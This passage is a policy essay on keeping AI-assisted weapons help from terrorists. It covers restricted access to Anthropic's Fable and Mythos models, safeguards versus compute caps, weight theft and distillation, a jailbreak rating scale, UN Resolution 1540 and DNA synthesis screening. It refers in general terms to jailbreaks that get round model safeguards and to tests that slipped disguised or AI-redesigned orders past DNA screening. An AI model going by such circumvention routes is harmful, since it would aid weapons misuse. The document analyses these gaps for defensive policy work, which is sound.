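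Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

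The episode shows that a state can cut off access to a finished model within hours and restore it within weeks, without limiting anyone's training. This was possible because the weights had never left servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. The episode is poor evidence, though, that the government chose the right target. Nationality is a bad guide to who is a terrorist, and American officials were worried at least partly about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

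### Why safeguards cost a state little power

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and so do their successors, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced in November. The public and restricted versions differ in their safeguards. A government can therefore require strict safeguards for the public while its own agencies use the same model without them.

A test in which models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks shows the value of that arrangement. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, while Opus 5 succeeded in 131. A state that relies on safeguards can keep Mythos's level of ability for its intelligence services and deny it to strangers, whereas a compute cap that had prevented Anthropic from training Mythos would have denied it to both.

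The public version loses little outside the restricted fields. On a general programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with safeguards on, compared with 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Companies can still use the public version for most of their work, so the state keeps most of the economic benefit.

Access controls may add to a state's power, since the government can favour its own organisations over foreign ones. In September, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. This makes such controls easier for the American government to accept, but the Chinese government will find it harder to regard them as a neutral measure against terrorism. The controls also give officials influence over business. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its head, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

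### Theft and leaks

A foreign intelligence service could steal a leading model's weights by bribing an engineer, placing an agent in the company or breaking into a supplier's computers. Few terrorist groups could do any of these things, and a group that stole the weights would still need expensive hardware to run the model. A state that stole them would have the same reasons to keep them from terrorists as it has with other dangerous weapons, though it might guard its copy badly.

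It would be worse if an insider posted the file online, because anyone could copy it and no company could take it back. Something similar happened in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody soon released them publicly. Vetted access to Mythos is much safer because customers have never received the weights.

Weight security doesn't prevent distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Fable has classifiers meant to detect it, and Anthropic has blocked one well-known technique for new accounts. A distilled copy would usually be weaker than the original, but whoever made it could release it without safeguards.

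The clearest advantage of a compute cap over safeguards is that thieves cannot steal a model that was never trained. This advantage applies only to models above the cap, however, and a government could first try requiring better security, which would also protect its lead over rivals.

### The least guarded model

If one company's safeguards block a terrorist, the terrorist can try another company's model. Suppose the best-guarded model would give an attacker 100 units of help without safeguards, and a poorly guarded competitor would give 80. Perfect safeguards on the first model then reduce the help the attacker gets by only 20 units, because the attacker switches to the second.

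Safeguards vary widely between companies, mainly because some put more effort and money into them than others, according to the UK's AISI, as reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Davies found that a model's capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks, so companies can't expect the problem to disappear as their models improve. Around the start of June, Anthropic predicted that competitors could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months.

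Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes five levels, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, how many tasks it works for, and how easily attackers could use it and discover it. A jailbreak that provides only what other public tools can provide adds nothing on the first measure. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but if one careless developer makes dangerous help public, other developers' failures to block the same help can look less serious.

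Chan proposes common American and Chinese guidelines, which would address the part of this problem that involves both countries. The guidelines would limit what models will produce and could include a shared list of high-risk uses. Most leading models come from these two countries, so their governments could cover most of the market. The governments could include example prompts and answers when they share information about attempted misuse, so that a method discovered in one country would not keep working in the other.

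Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, suggests that the two countries each begin by adopting basic safeguards on answers about chemistry and biology, while regulators and researchers hold limited technical exchanges. Each government could do this without showing the other its weights, its training methods or the models its agencies use. Each could also check much of the other's compliance by opening an ordinary account and asking test questions. This is far easier than inspecting a data centre. Inspectors would have to look like normal customers, though, because a company might treat accounts it suspects are theirs more strictly than others.

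The guidelines would need to specify how well safeguards must resist attack. Requiring a minimum standard in independent tests would be better than only listing forbidden subjects, because a model could refuse every direct request on those subjects and still answer after ten minutes of effort to get around its safeguards. Governments would have to agree on the tests and keep the most dangerous questions secret. They would also have to agree on which uses are legitimate. For example, Anthropic blocks penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but another government might reasonably want its companies to allow it.

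Under common rules, a company that blocked doubtful requests would also lose fewer customers to more permissive rivals. It could still lose customers to developers in other countries, and filters on a company's servers would not stop misuse of models that people run on their own machines.

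## What does Security Council Resolution 1540 require, and does it reach AI?

Guidelines agreed between the United States and China would not bind developers in other countries, but the UN Security Council can bind every member state. In 2004 it used that power to adopt Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and is still the main international law on the subject. The resolution does not mention AI, and whether it covers AI models anyway depends largely on a definition in a footnote.

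President George W. Bush proposed such a resolution to the UN General Assembly in 2003. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different members and rules, and they dealt mostly with what governments did. But private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying weapons-related goods and knowledge, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The most notorious supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and the Security Council adopted the resolution on 28 April.

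### What the text requires

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the resolution in full. The paragraphs that create obligations begin with the word "Decides". Paragraph 1 bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Paragraph 2 requires states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things, or attempting, assisting or financing them.

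Paragraph 3 is the most relevant to AI. It requires states to set up domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials". They must keep account of these items, secure them in production, use, storage and transport, and police their borders against smugglers and brokers. They must also control exports, including goods in transit through the country, the financing and transport of a sale, and the end user.

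Other paragraphs encourage action without requiring it. Paragraph 6 calls on states to draw up, "when necessary", control lists of sensitive goods that need a licence. Paragraph 7 invites states with money and expertise to help those without, and paragraph 8 calls on governments to inform industry of its obligations. Even the binding paragraphs give governments a lot of discretion, since they require "appropriate effective" laws and each government initially judges for itself what that means.

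The obligations cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They do not cover cyberattacks, although AI models probably help attackers more with these than with any other kind of attack. On a plain reading, they do not cover radiological weapons either.

The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it powers against threats to international peace. Member states promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the resolution binds even those that never joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a legal briefing from the year the resolution was adopted, noted that this route was quicker than making a treaty. The briefing added that the resolution did not authorise force, and that its effect would depend largely on the monitoring committee and on supportive states.

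That body, the 1540 Committee, consists of the Council's fifteen members, assisted by up to nine experts. The Council initially created it for two years and has kept extending it. In November 2022, all fifteen members voted to keep it until 30 November 2032. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) called the negotiations before the vote difficult. The Committee must also review how well states have carried out the resolution, and the next review is due by December 2027.

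The resolution called on states to send the Committee a first report within six months. The Committee records what it learns in a matrix, a table with fields for the obligations. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, an X in a field shows only that a state has taken relevant steps, which may still fall short of the obligation. The Committee is not a sanctions committee and does not investigate or prosecute violations. Much of its work is matching states that need help with states that offer it.

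Few governments gain anything by letting terrorists get a nuclear weapon. A state that fails to guard a laboratory probably lacks money, trained staff or interest, so help with drafting a law may achieve more than a threat. Resolution 1540 is much weaker against a government that deliberately arms terrorists, because nobody has the job of catching governments that do this. An agreement to cap compute could hardly work without stronger enforcement, because each state would have a strong reason to cheat.

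### Denial without disarmament

Resolution 1540 obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, but it doesn't oblige any state to give up its own. Under paragraph 5, nothing in it alters the rights and obligations of states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. Those five are also the Security Council's permanent members, and each can veto its resolutions. They debated the American draft among themselves for months before opening the discussion to the ten elected members, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

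This makes the resolution a useful precedent for states that want to cooperate against terrorists without restraining themselves. The United States and Russia each had thousands of nuclear warheads in 2004, and they could agree that terrorists should have none without agreeing on how many to keep themselves. The nuclear powers did accept a duty to account for their own weapons and materials and guard them, because a terrorist might steal them. An AI agreement like this would let a state train whatever models it liked, as long as it secured the weights and controlled who used the models.

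The precedent is less helpful for deciding what to control. When the resolution was adopted in 2004, governments already had lists of dangerous pathogens, chemicals and nuclear equipment from decades of treaties and export rules. They have no comparable list of dangerous AI models. Most businesses also have no use for enriched uranium, whereas a model that can explain virology may be the same one that millions of people use to write emails.

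### Could a model be a "related material"?

The footnote in the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also fall under a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement or appear on a national control list.

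A model that gives a novice real help with growing a virus easily meets the condition about use, even if nearly everyone else uses it harmlessly. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, reads the resolution more narrowly, so that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, seem to fall outside it because its provisions concern only applications meant for weapons. The definition of related materials doesn't support this reading. It lacks the words "specially designed", which limit the definition of means of delivery (missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems). The United Nations' own explanation of the resolution also refers to dual-use materials. Punzi is right that there is a gap, but it comes from the other condition.

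No treaty on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons mentions AI models. The best-known multilateral arrangement for biology and chemistry is the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. Its lists mainly cover pathogens, chemicals and equipment, plus some technology and software closely tied to them. A general-purpose model would therefore normally count as a "related material" under the resolution only if a government put it on a national control list.

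It is also unclear whether weights are "technology". Export controls usually distinguish software from technology, which means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. The footnote to Resolution 1540 mentions technology but not software, whereas an older EU regulation, quoted in a paper that EU Monitor hosts, defined export to include the electronic transmission of "software or technology". Weights seem more like software because they are a file that a computer runs. But a government could reasonably call them technology too if the file holds, in usable form, the knowledge needed to produce a controlled pathogen.

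An AI service is harder to fit into the definition, because its customers receive only answers. If an answer contains a production method that export law already controls, sending it abroad could count as an export of technology, just as emailing a blueprint would. The resolution might therefore cover a dangerous answer even when it doesn't cover the model that produced it. Paragraph 3 mentions "services", but only those connected with an export, such as financing and transport.

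Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply without any list. A government that knowingly gave a model to a group trying to make nerve agent would breach paragraph 1 by supporting that group. An engineer who deliberately removed a model's safeguards for the same group would be giving assistance that paragraph 2 requires states to outlaw. The engineer's employer could be liable too, because the resolution's definition of a non-state actor includes any entity acting without a state's lawful authority, which covers private companies.

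If a company carelessly released a poorly guarded model and a terrorist it had never heard of misused it, the company would probably not have broken any law that the resolution obliges its government to pass. The resolution doesn't define "assist", and criminal law usually requires some knowledge or intent before it treats help as complicity. Rules against assistance therefore leave out most of the danger from AI, since a terrorist with an ordinary account or a downloaded model doesn't need an accomplice.

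### What one state could do, and what needs the Council

Suppose a government's control list covers the weights of any model that gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The duties in paragraph 3 would then apply to those weights, and most of these duties make sense for a closed model. The developer would have to know where every copy was, protect the buildings that held the copies, and get a licence before moving one to a foreign data centre. End-user controls would resemble the vetting that Anthropic already does for Mythos. Border guards could do little to stop a file sent over the internet, but police could pursue people who traded in stolen copies.

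These duties are hard to apply to published model weights. No government can account for the copies of a file that anyone can download, and export control systems commonly exempt information that is already public.

A national listing would mainly create duties for the state that made it. The Committee neither requires nor endorses any particular list, and each state may adopt the one it considers appropriate. A broader reading, under which an item on any country's list becomes a related material everywhere, is arguable, but it would let one government write obligations for 192 others. If the United States listed certain weights, it would owe the duties in paragraph 3 and China would not. The United States could also remove the weights from its list at any time. It doesn't need the resolution to restrict access to models, as it showed in June when it used export controls to bar foreigners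 from Fable and Mythos. A terrorist could also turn to models from a country that had listed nothing, a problem Chan raised about safeguards.

Several states could list models together, for example through the Australia Group. The group's members could then argue that a multilateral arrangement now "covered" those models and that every UN member had to control them. China and Russia do not belong to the group and would probably reject that argument. Pakistan, which is not a member either, warned the Council in August 2025 that export control groups should not become "exclusive clubs", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025).

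The Committee can give advice without changing the law. In December 2025 it approved its first voluntary technical reference guide, on export controls. It could write another on AI models, or add a field for them to the matrix, whose template dates from 2017. Either step would give governments that wanted to act a common starting point, without obliging any state to do anything. In practice, though, one determined member can block either step.

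The Security Council would need to adopt a new resolution under Chapter VII to require every state to control AI models. That would take nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. In paragraph 11 of Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Council said it intended to take further decisions if needed. Punzi proposes extending the resolution to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with guidelines for implementing the extension.

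Punzi also looks beyond terrorism and treats generative AI as a potential weapon of mass destruction in its own right, partly because demagogues could use it for propaganda. A resolution that covered both election disinformation and nerve gas would give governments an excuse to censor their critics and would be much harder to pass. Punzi's evidence on weapons is also dated. It includes a late 2023 rating in which OpenAI judged its models a low risk for helping people create such weapons, but by July 2025 the company was treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry.

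A narrower resolution could classify models above a certain tested level of weapons uplift as "related materials" and require states to make developers secure the weights, check customers and maintain safeguards. Its coverage would depend on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it, and states could keep training stronger models for themselves. Governments would first have to agree on the test, though, and even the leading companies currently measure uplift against different thresholds.

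### What states have told the Council about AI

In March 2023, Abushahab, the United Arab Emirates' deputy ambassador to the UN, warned the Security Council that AI might help terrorists and similar groups get or build weapons of mass destruction. He wanted governments and technology companies to work together on safeguards and monitoring, but did not suggest limits on training.

At the August 2025 briefing, Algeria's delegate said that rapid technological advances, including AI, had intensified the threat. South Korea's delegate wanted the Committee to consider whether the matrix was still adequate. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the United Kingdom's statement to the next briefing on 16 March 2026, MacNaughtan said, without naming AI, that the spread of "new and advanced technologies" had made the danger "more acute, not less".

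China's delegate was the only speaker that day to mention AI, which the American statement left out, according to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026). He called on all countries to strengthen oversight of AI, gene editing and other emerging technologies so that non-state actors could not abuse them for proliferation. This is a clearer official statement of the aim China shares with the United States than anything in the two countries' summit announcements that year. But he also said that nonproliferation should not come at the expense of scientific progress, and he opposed the "abuse of export controls". China may therefore support a duty to supervise AI while resisting the kind of list that would make the existing duty apply to it.

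Russia's delegate objected to bringing "the development of new technologies" into the Committee's work, arguing that this goes beyond the resolution. That position is hard to defend because Russia voted for the 2022 renewal, which, according to the Associated Press (2022), calls on the Committee and all UN members to take account of how non-state actors use rapid advances in science and technology. Russia can still obstruct guidance on AI.

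None of the speakers in March proposed extending the resolution to AI. Academics and UN staff are discussing the subject in more detail. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and a group of British universities began a project on it in September 2025, described in UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025). A symposium the following June considered how AI, tools sold as remote services and transfers of knowledge without physical goods are changing the risks. These are the right questions to ask about AI models, but the participants can't make rules. Governments could take up their ideas at the 2027 review, which MacNaughtan wants to produce recommendations for strengthening the resolution.

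### How well states have carried it out

Nearly every government has taken part in the reporting system, and far fewer have gone beyond the basics.

| What states have done | Number of states | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a first report | 185 of 193 | March 2026 |
| Added information after their first report | 124 | January 2023 |
| Named an official as contact point | 157 | March 2026 |
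| Produced a voluntary national action plan | 48 | August 2025 |

The number of first reports was already 185 in January 2023, so the last eight states have still not reported after more than three years of reminders. A report also contains only a government's own account of its laws. The 1540 Committee's *Rapport du Comité du Conseil de sécurité créé par la résolution 1540* (2011) provides better evidence of change. It found that at least 140 states had laws prohibiting the proliferation of these weapons, up from 65 in 2006. The resolution probably caused some of this increase, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires its members to pass laws, and some of the increase may only reflect better information.

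Export controls have spread more slowly. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have national export control laws, and counts this as considerable progress. The other five still have none, 22 years after the Council made export controls compulsory. A government that does not yet license sales of sensitive laboratory equipment is unlikely to do much about AI models soon. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024), the 2022 review of the resolution concluded that full implementation remained a long-term task.

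The Committee has had trouble filling its posts and agreeing on its work. In March 2026 it had no chair, because Council members had not agreed on who would lead the various committees, and three of its nine expert posts were vacant, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States gave the annual briefing because it was president of the Council that month. The year before, the Committee had failed to agree on a work programme after six revisions, but it adopted the 2026 programme after a single draft. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat who worked on the 2026 programme, told UNODA that the drafters had deliberately avoided subjects that might cause disagreement. Guidance on AI would probably be one of those subjects.

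In August 2025 the United States accused Russia of keeping the Committee's experts away from conferences and training, particularly events that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with sensitive topics such as synthetic pathogens. Russia says the experts must stay under the Committee's strict direction. The American delegate also accused China of blocking the 2025 work programme by spreading false claims about how export controls affect trade, which China denied. These disputes have obstructed the Committee's work, even though all three governments say they want to keep the weapons from terrorists and voted for the ten-year renewal.

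Nobody knows how many attacks the resolution has prevented. The database that Gupta and colleagues used contains no biological attack with 100 or more casualties since 1990, either in the fourteen years before the resolution or in the years since. The resolution gives governments a legal basis for measures such as guarding nuclear material, licensing exports and perhaps screening DNA orders. How much of the danger these downstream measures remove depends on how well governments carry them out.

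### The Council as legislature

States normally accept new international law by signing treaties. In 2004, the fifteen governments on the Security Council instead wrote general and permanent rules for all other states, many of which had not joined the relevant treaties. Indonesia raised this concern at a Council debate in 2007, and Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might be used to undermine the Charter and existing agreements.

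Defenders can answer that every member accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN. They can also argue that a terrorist needs only one badly guarded country, so a treaty that reluctant states could ignore would leave the danger in place. The Council had already required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than a third of UN members spoke in an open debate on the resolution, although it took place only six days before the vote. The resolution also leaves each parliament to write its own laws.

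### The charge of a double standard

In the same 2007 debate, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa complained that measures such as Resolution 1540 were drawing attention away from disarmament. According to Reaching Critical Will, South Africa argued that the threat of a nuclear catastrophe would last as long as the weapons existed. On this view, the nuclear powers were keeping their own arsenals while telling other states to pay for guards, laws and inspectors.

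A state without nuclear weapons still gains if terrorists have none, however many warheads the nuclear powers keep. The resolution also leaves in place the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and its preamble encourages states to fully carry out the disarmament treaties they have joined. The resolution is therefore worth having, but this doesn't make the bargain fair, because nothing in the text obliges the nuclear powers to disarm any faster.

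An AI agreement on the same pattern would draw the same complaint, because countries without leading models would have to police their companies and laboratories while the United States and China kept training stronger models. Drafters could make the terms more attractive by offering the other countries help with the costs and access to well-guarded models for medicine and cyber defence.

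## Which controls on materials work whatever AI model a terrorist has?

A terrorist can get instructions for making a weapon from an AI model with no safeguards, but not the ingredients. To make a biological weapon, a group needs a dangerous organism or the DNA to build one, equipment to grow it, and people who can do the laboratory work. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to control such materials. A DNA manufacturer can block a dangerous order whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, an AI model with safeguards or one without.

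A control at one stage of an attack can offset a model's help at other stages. In the invented five-stage attack, a model's help at two stages raised the success rate from about 3 to about 10 per cent. If governments then cut the group's chance of getting the materials from 50 to 10 per cent, the success rate falls to about 2 per cent, lower than before the model existed. This assumes that the model doesn't help the group get materials, which a capable model might do.

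### How a company checks a DNA order

Biologists routinely order DNA online by sending a sequence of letters to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) calls this step a critical point of control, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could build poliovirus chemically. Private firms developed screening software for DNA companies in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

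The software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and flags any close match. Many flags are false alarms because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a biologist then judges whether the flagged piece could do harm.

The company also checks the customer. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and software can't tell that researcher from an impostor. Staff confirm who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that suppliers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer. These checks are cheap. RAND assumes €100 for each flagged order, and some companies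 say checking a customer costs about $20.

Suppliers of live organisms need to check customers too. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by post from a reputable culture collection. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime then, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress tightened the rules on such transfers the following year.

### Who has to screen

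| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025 | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from 2024 | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary |
| China | Biosecurity Law in force since 2021 | Buyers of listed agents and equipment, who must register them; the law sets no specific duty to screen DNA orders |

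The American policy is the most detailed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous system, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will set the standards and test whether suppliers meet them. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

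But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a terrorist is unlikely to have a federal research grant. It will therefore stop terrorists mainly if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to do so, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

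Congress could close this gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department regulate the industry. NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI backed compulsory screening in a June letter, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is unsurprising, since other companies would do the screening. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, which is stronger evidence that the burden is tolerable, though they would also benefit from a law that stopped careless competitors from undercutting them.

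The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *European biotech act*). The act would impose screening and reporting duties on sellers of certain high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Commission could also issue guidance on recognising suspicious transactions and on test purchases by inspectors. In June 2026, Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap* reported that full negotiations between the EU institutions had not begun.

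RAND estimates that voluntary guidance on screening would bring the EU net benefits of €193 million a year, a condition on research funding about €1.1 billion, and a compulsory rule about €4.6 billion. The American policy resembles the funding condition, which yields less than a quarter of the net benefit of a compulsory rule. A compulsory rule does better because it leaves buyers few suppliers that don't screen. These figures depend on guesses about very rare disasters and include accidents as well as attacks. Part of RAND's funding also came from Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening. The cost estimate is more reliable. RAND's benefit-to-cost ratio of six to one implies that a compulsory rule would cost the whole EU roughly €0.9 billion a year, and RAND thinks the true cost may be lower.

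Chinese rules matter because China has a large DNA industry. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for compulsory screening in their joint statement. Their call has no legal force in China or the United States, but it suggests that American and Chinese experts can agree on screening without discussing anyone's AI models.

### How well screening works

To test how well DNA companies screen orders, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised requests for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's approval. The group reported in 2024 that 36 suppliers shipped the DNA. The test shows that skilled people can get past screening systems, but it is weak evidence of how often companies catch a novice, because the experts who designed the disguise knew how screening works.

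A larger test concerned proteins redesigned by AI. A protein's function depends on its shape, and AI design tools can propose new sequences that may keep a similar shape. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. They ran these through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The researchers shared the problem confidentially, and software makers updated their programs before the paper appeared. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

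Nobody made the altered proteins in this study, so it can't show how many of them would have been harmful. A novice would struggle to redesign a protein and check that it still worked, so the remaining 3 per cent would mostly help skilled teams. Defenders found the weakness and repaired it, which is encouraging, but they will have to keep doing so. Writing for Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. The controls on DNA don't depend on a particular model's safeguards, but they must keep up with what the best available models can do.

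Google DeepMind has developed a way to put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins, and a DNA company could look for that mark. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the method as a proof of concept. It would not affect a terrorist who used a tool that doesn't add the mark.

Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those caught a particular order, 72 per cent of suppliers would stop it. A buyer who tried three suppliers at random would still have about a 63 per cent chance of getting the order past at least one. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as refusing them. The buyer's first order would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught, and if the supplier reported it to the police,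 they might stop the buyer before a second attempt.

### Gaps that screening leaves

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. The new American policy requires certified suppliers' machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this applies only to new machines (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones but doesn't require them to. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing these machines.

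Suppliers in countries without screening rules are another gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread abroad because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but a small company that sells only at home would have no such incentive to screen.

Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch. A group might steal a pathogen from a laboratory or find one in nature, and screening would not detect it. Laboratory security and border checks cover some of these routes. But according to Atanda's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026), American border agents lack standard protocols for identifying suspect biological material.

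Laboratory skill, which held back most novices in the 2025 trial, may also become easier to buy. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists laboratory automation among developments that lower barriers to misuse. Companies already do experiments for paying clients, and a terrorist who hired one would need far less practice. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme to make these services, and supplies of live pathogens, more secure. Checking a client's identity and purpose would work much as it does for DNA orders.

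All these measures need money and staff. NIST's new duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide, and a future president could revise the policy.

### Shared export lists

The Australia Group tries to stop buyers from getting sensitive goods abroad. Australia brought the first members together in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly with materials from Western companies. The group's 43 members, including the EU, agree on lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and each member requires export licences for the listed items under its own law. The lists also cover genetic material from listed pathogens and some automated DNA synthesisers.

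When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This deals with what Chan calls safety arbitrage, but only among members. The group's decisions aren't legally binding, and China and Russia, which have their own export controls, don't take part in its consultations. Export licences also don't cover purchases within one country, so a terrorist doesn't need one to buy from a local supplier.

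### Chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons

Making a nerve agent requires particular chemicals, called precursors, and few customers have a legitimate use for the most dangerous ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts these precursors, and its inspectors visit the plants that members declare. Before the convention took effect, Aum Shinrikyo bought its precursors through companies it controlled. Sellers would now be more likely to question such orders.

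Many other poisonous chemicals are too common in industry to restrict so tightly, so controls on precursors make the worst attacks harder but leave cruder ones possible. This probably helps explain why so few of the chemical attacks in the database used by Gupta and colleagues caused mass casualties.

The barrier to nuclear weapons is much stronger. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires industrial facilities that no terrorist group is known to have had. A group would have to steal the material or persuade a state to supply it. Governments can concentrate on guarding a limited number of sites. By the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count, the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1992 to 22. Radiological weapons are easier to make because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, which are harder to guard than a few stockpiles.

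A cyberattack requires no comparable material. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a flaw in someone's software, and no licensing system could keep computers and internet connections from terrorists. Defenders can reduce the damage by repairing flaws and keeping backups, whatever model the attacker used, but these measures protect particular targets and don't stop anyone from obtaining the weapon.

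### What the Biological Weapons Convention leaves unchecked

Negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The lack of inspectors is a serious weakness in controlling states, as the secret Soviet programme showed, but it matters less for terrorism. Inspectors would mostly visit vaccine factories and research laboratories that governments had declared, not a terrorist's rented workshop. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, but the Islamic State still made and used mustard agent in Iraq and Syria.

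The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification creates some indirect danger. A hidden state programme trains people and keeps dangerous strains, and a terrorist group could acquire either through theft, defection or deliberate transfer. The convention also requires each member to prevent biological weapons within its own territory, but no inspector checks whether it does. A state can still screen DNA orders and license its laboratories without waiting for its rivals to accept inspections.

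### How much of premise 3 depends on these controls

Premise 3 is that downstream measures remove most of the danger. For nuclear terrorism, the premise depends almost entirely on controls on materials, which are strong. For cyber terrorism, controls on materials don't help. For biological terrorism, which accounts for most of the worst possible harm, they are useful but incomplete.

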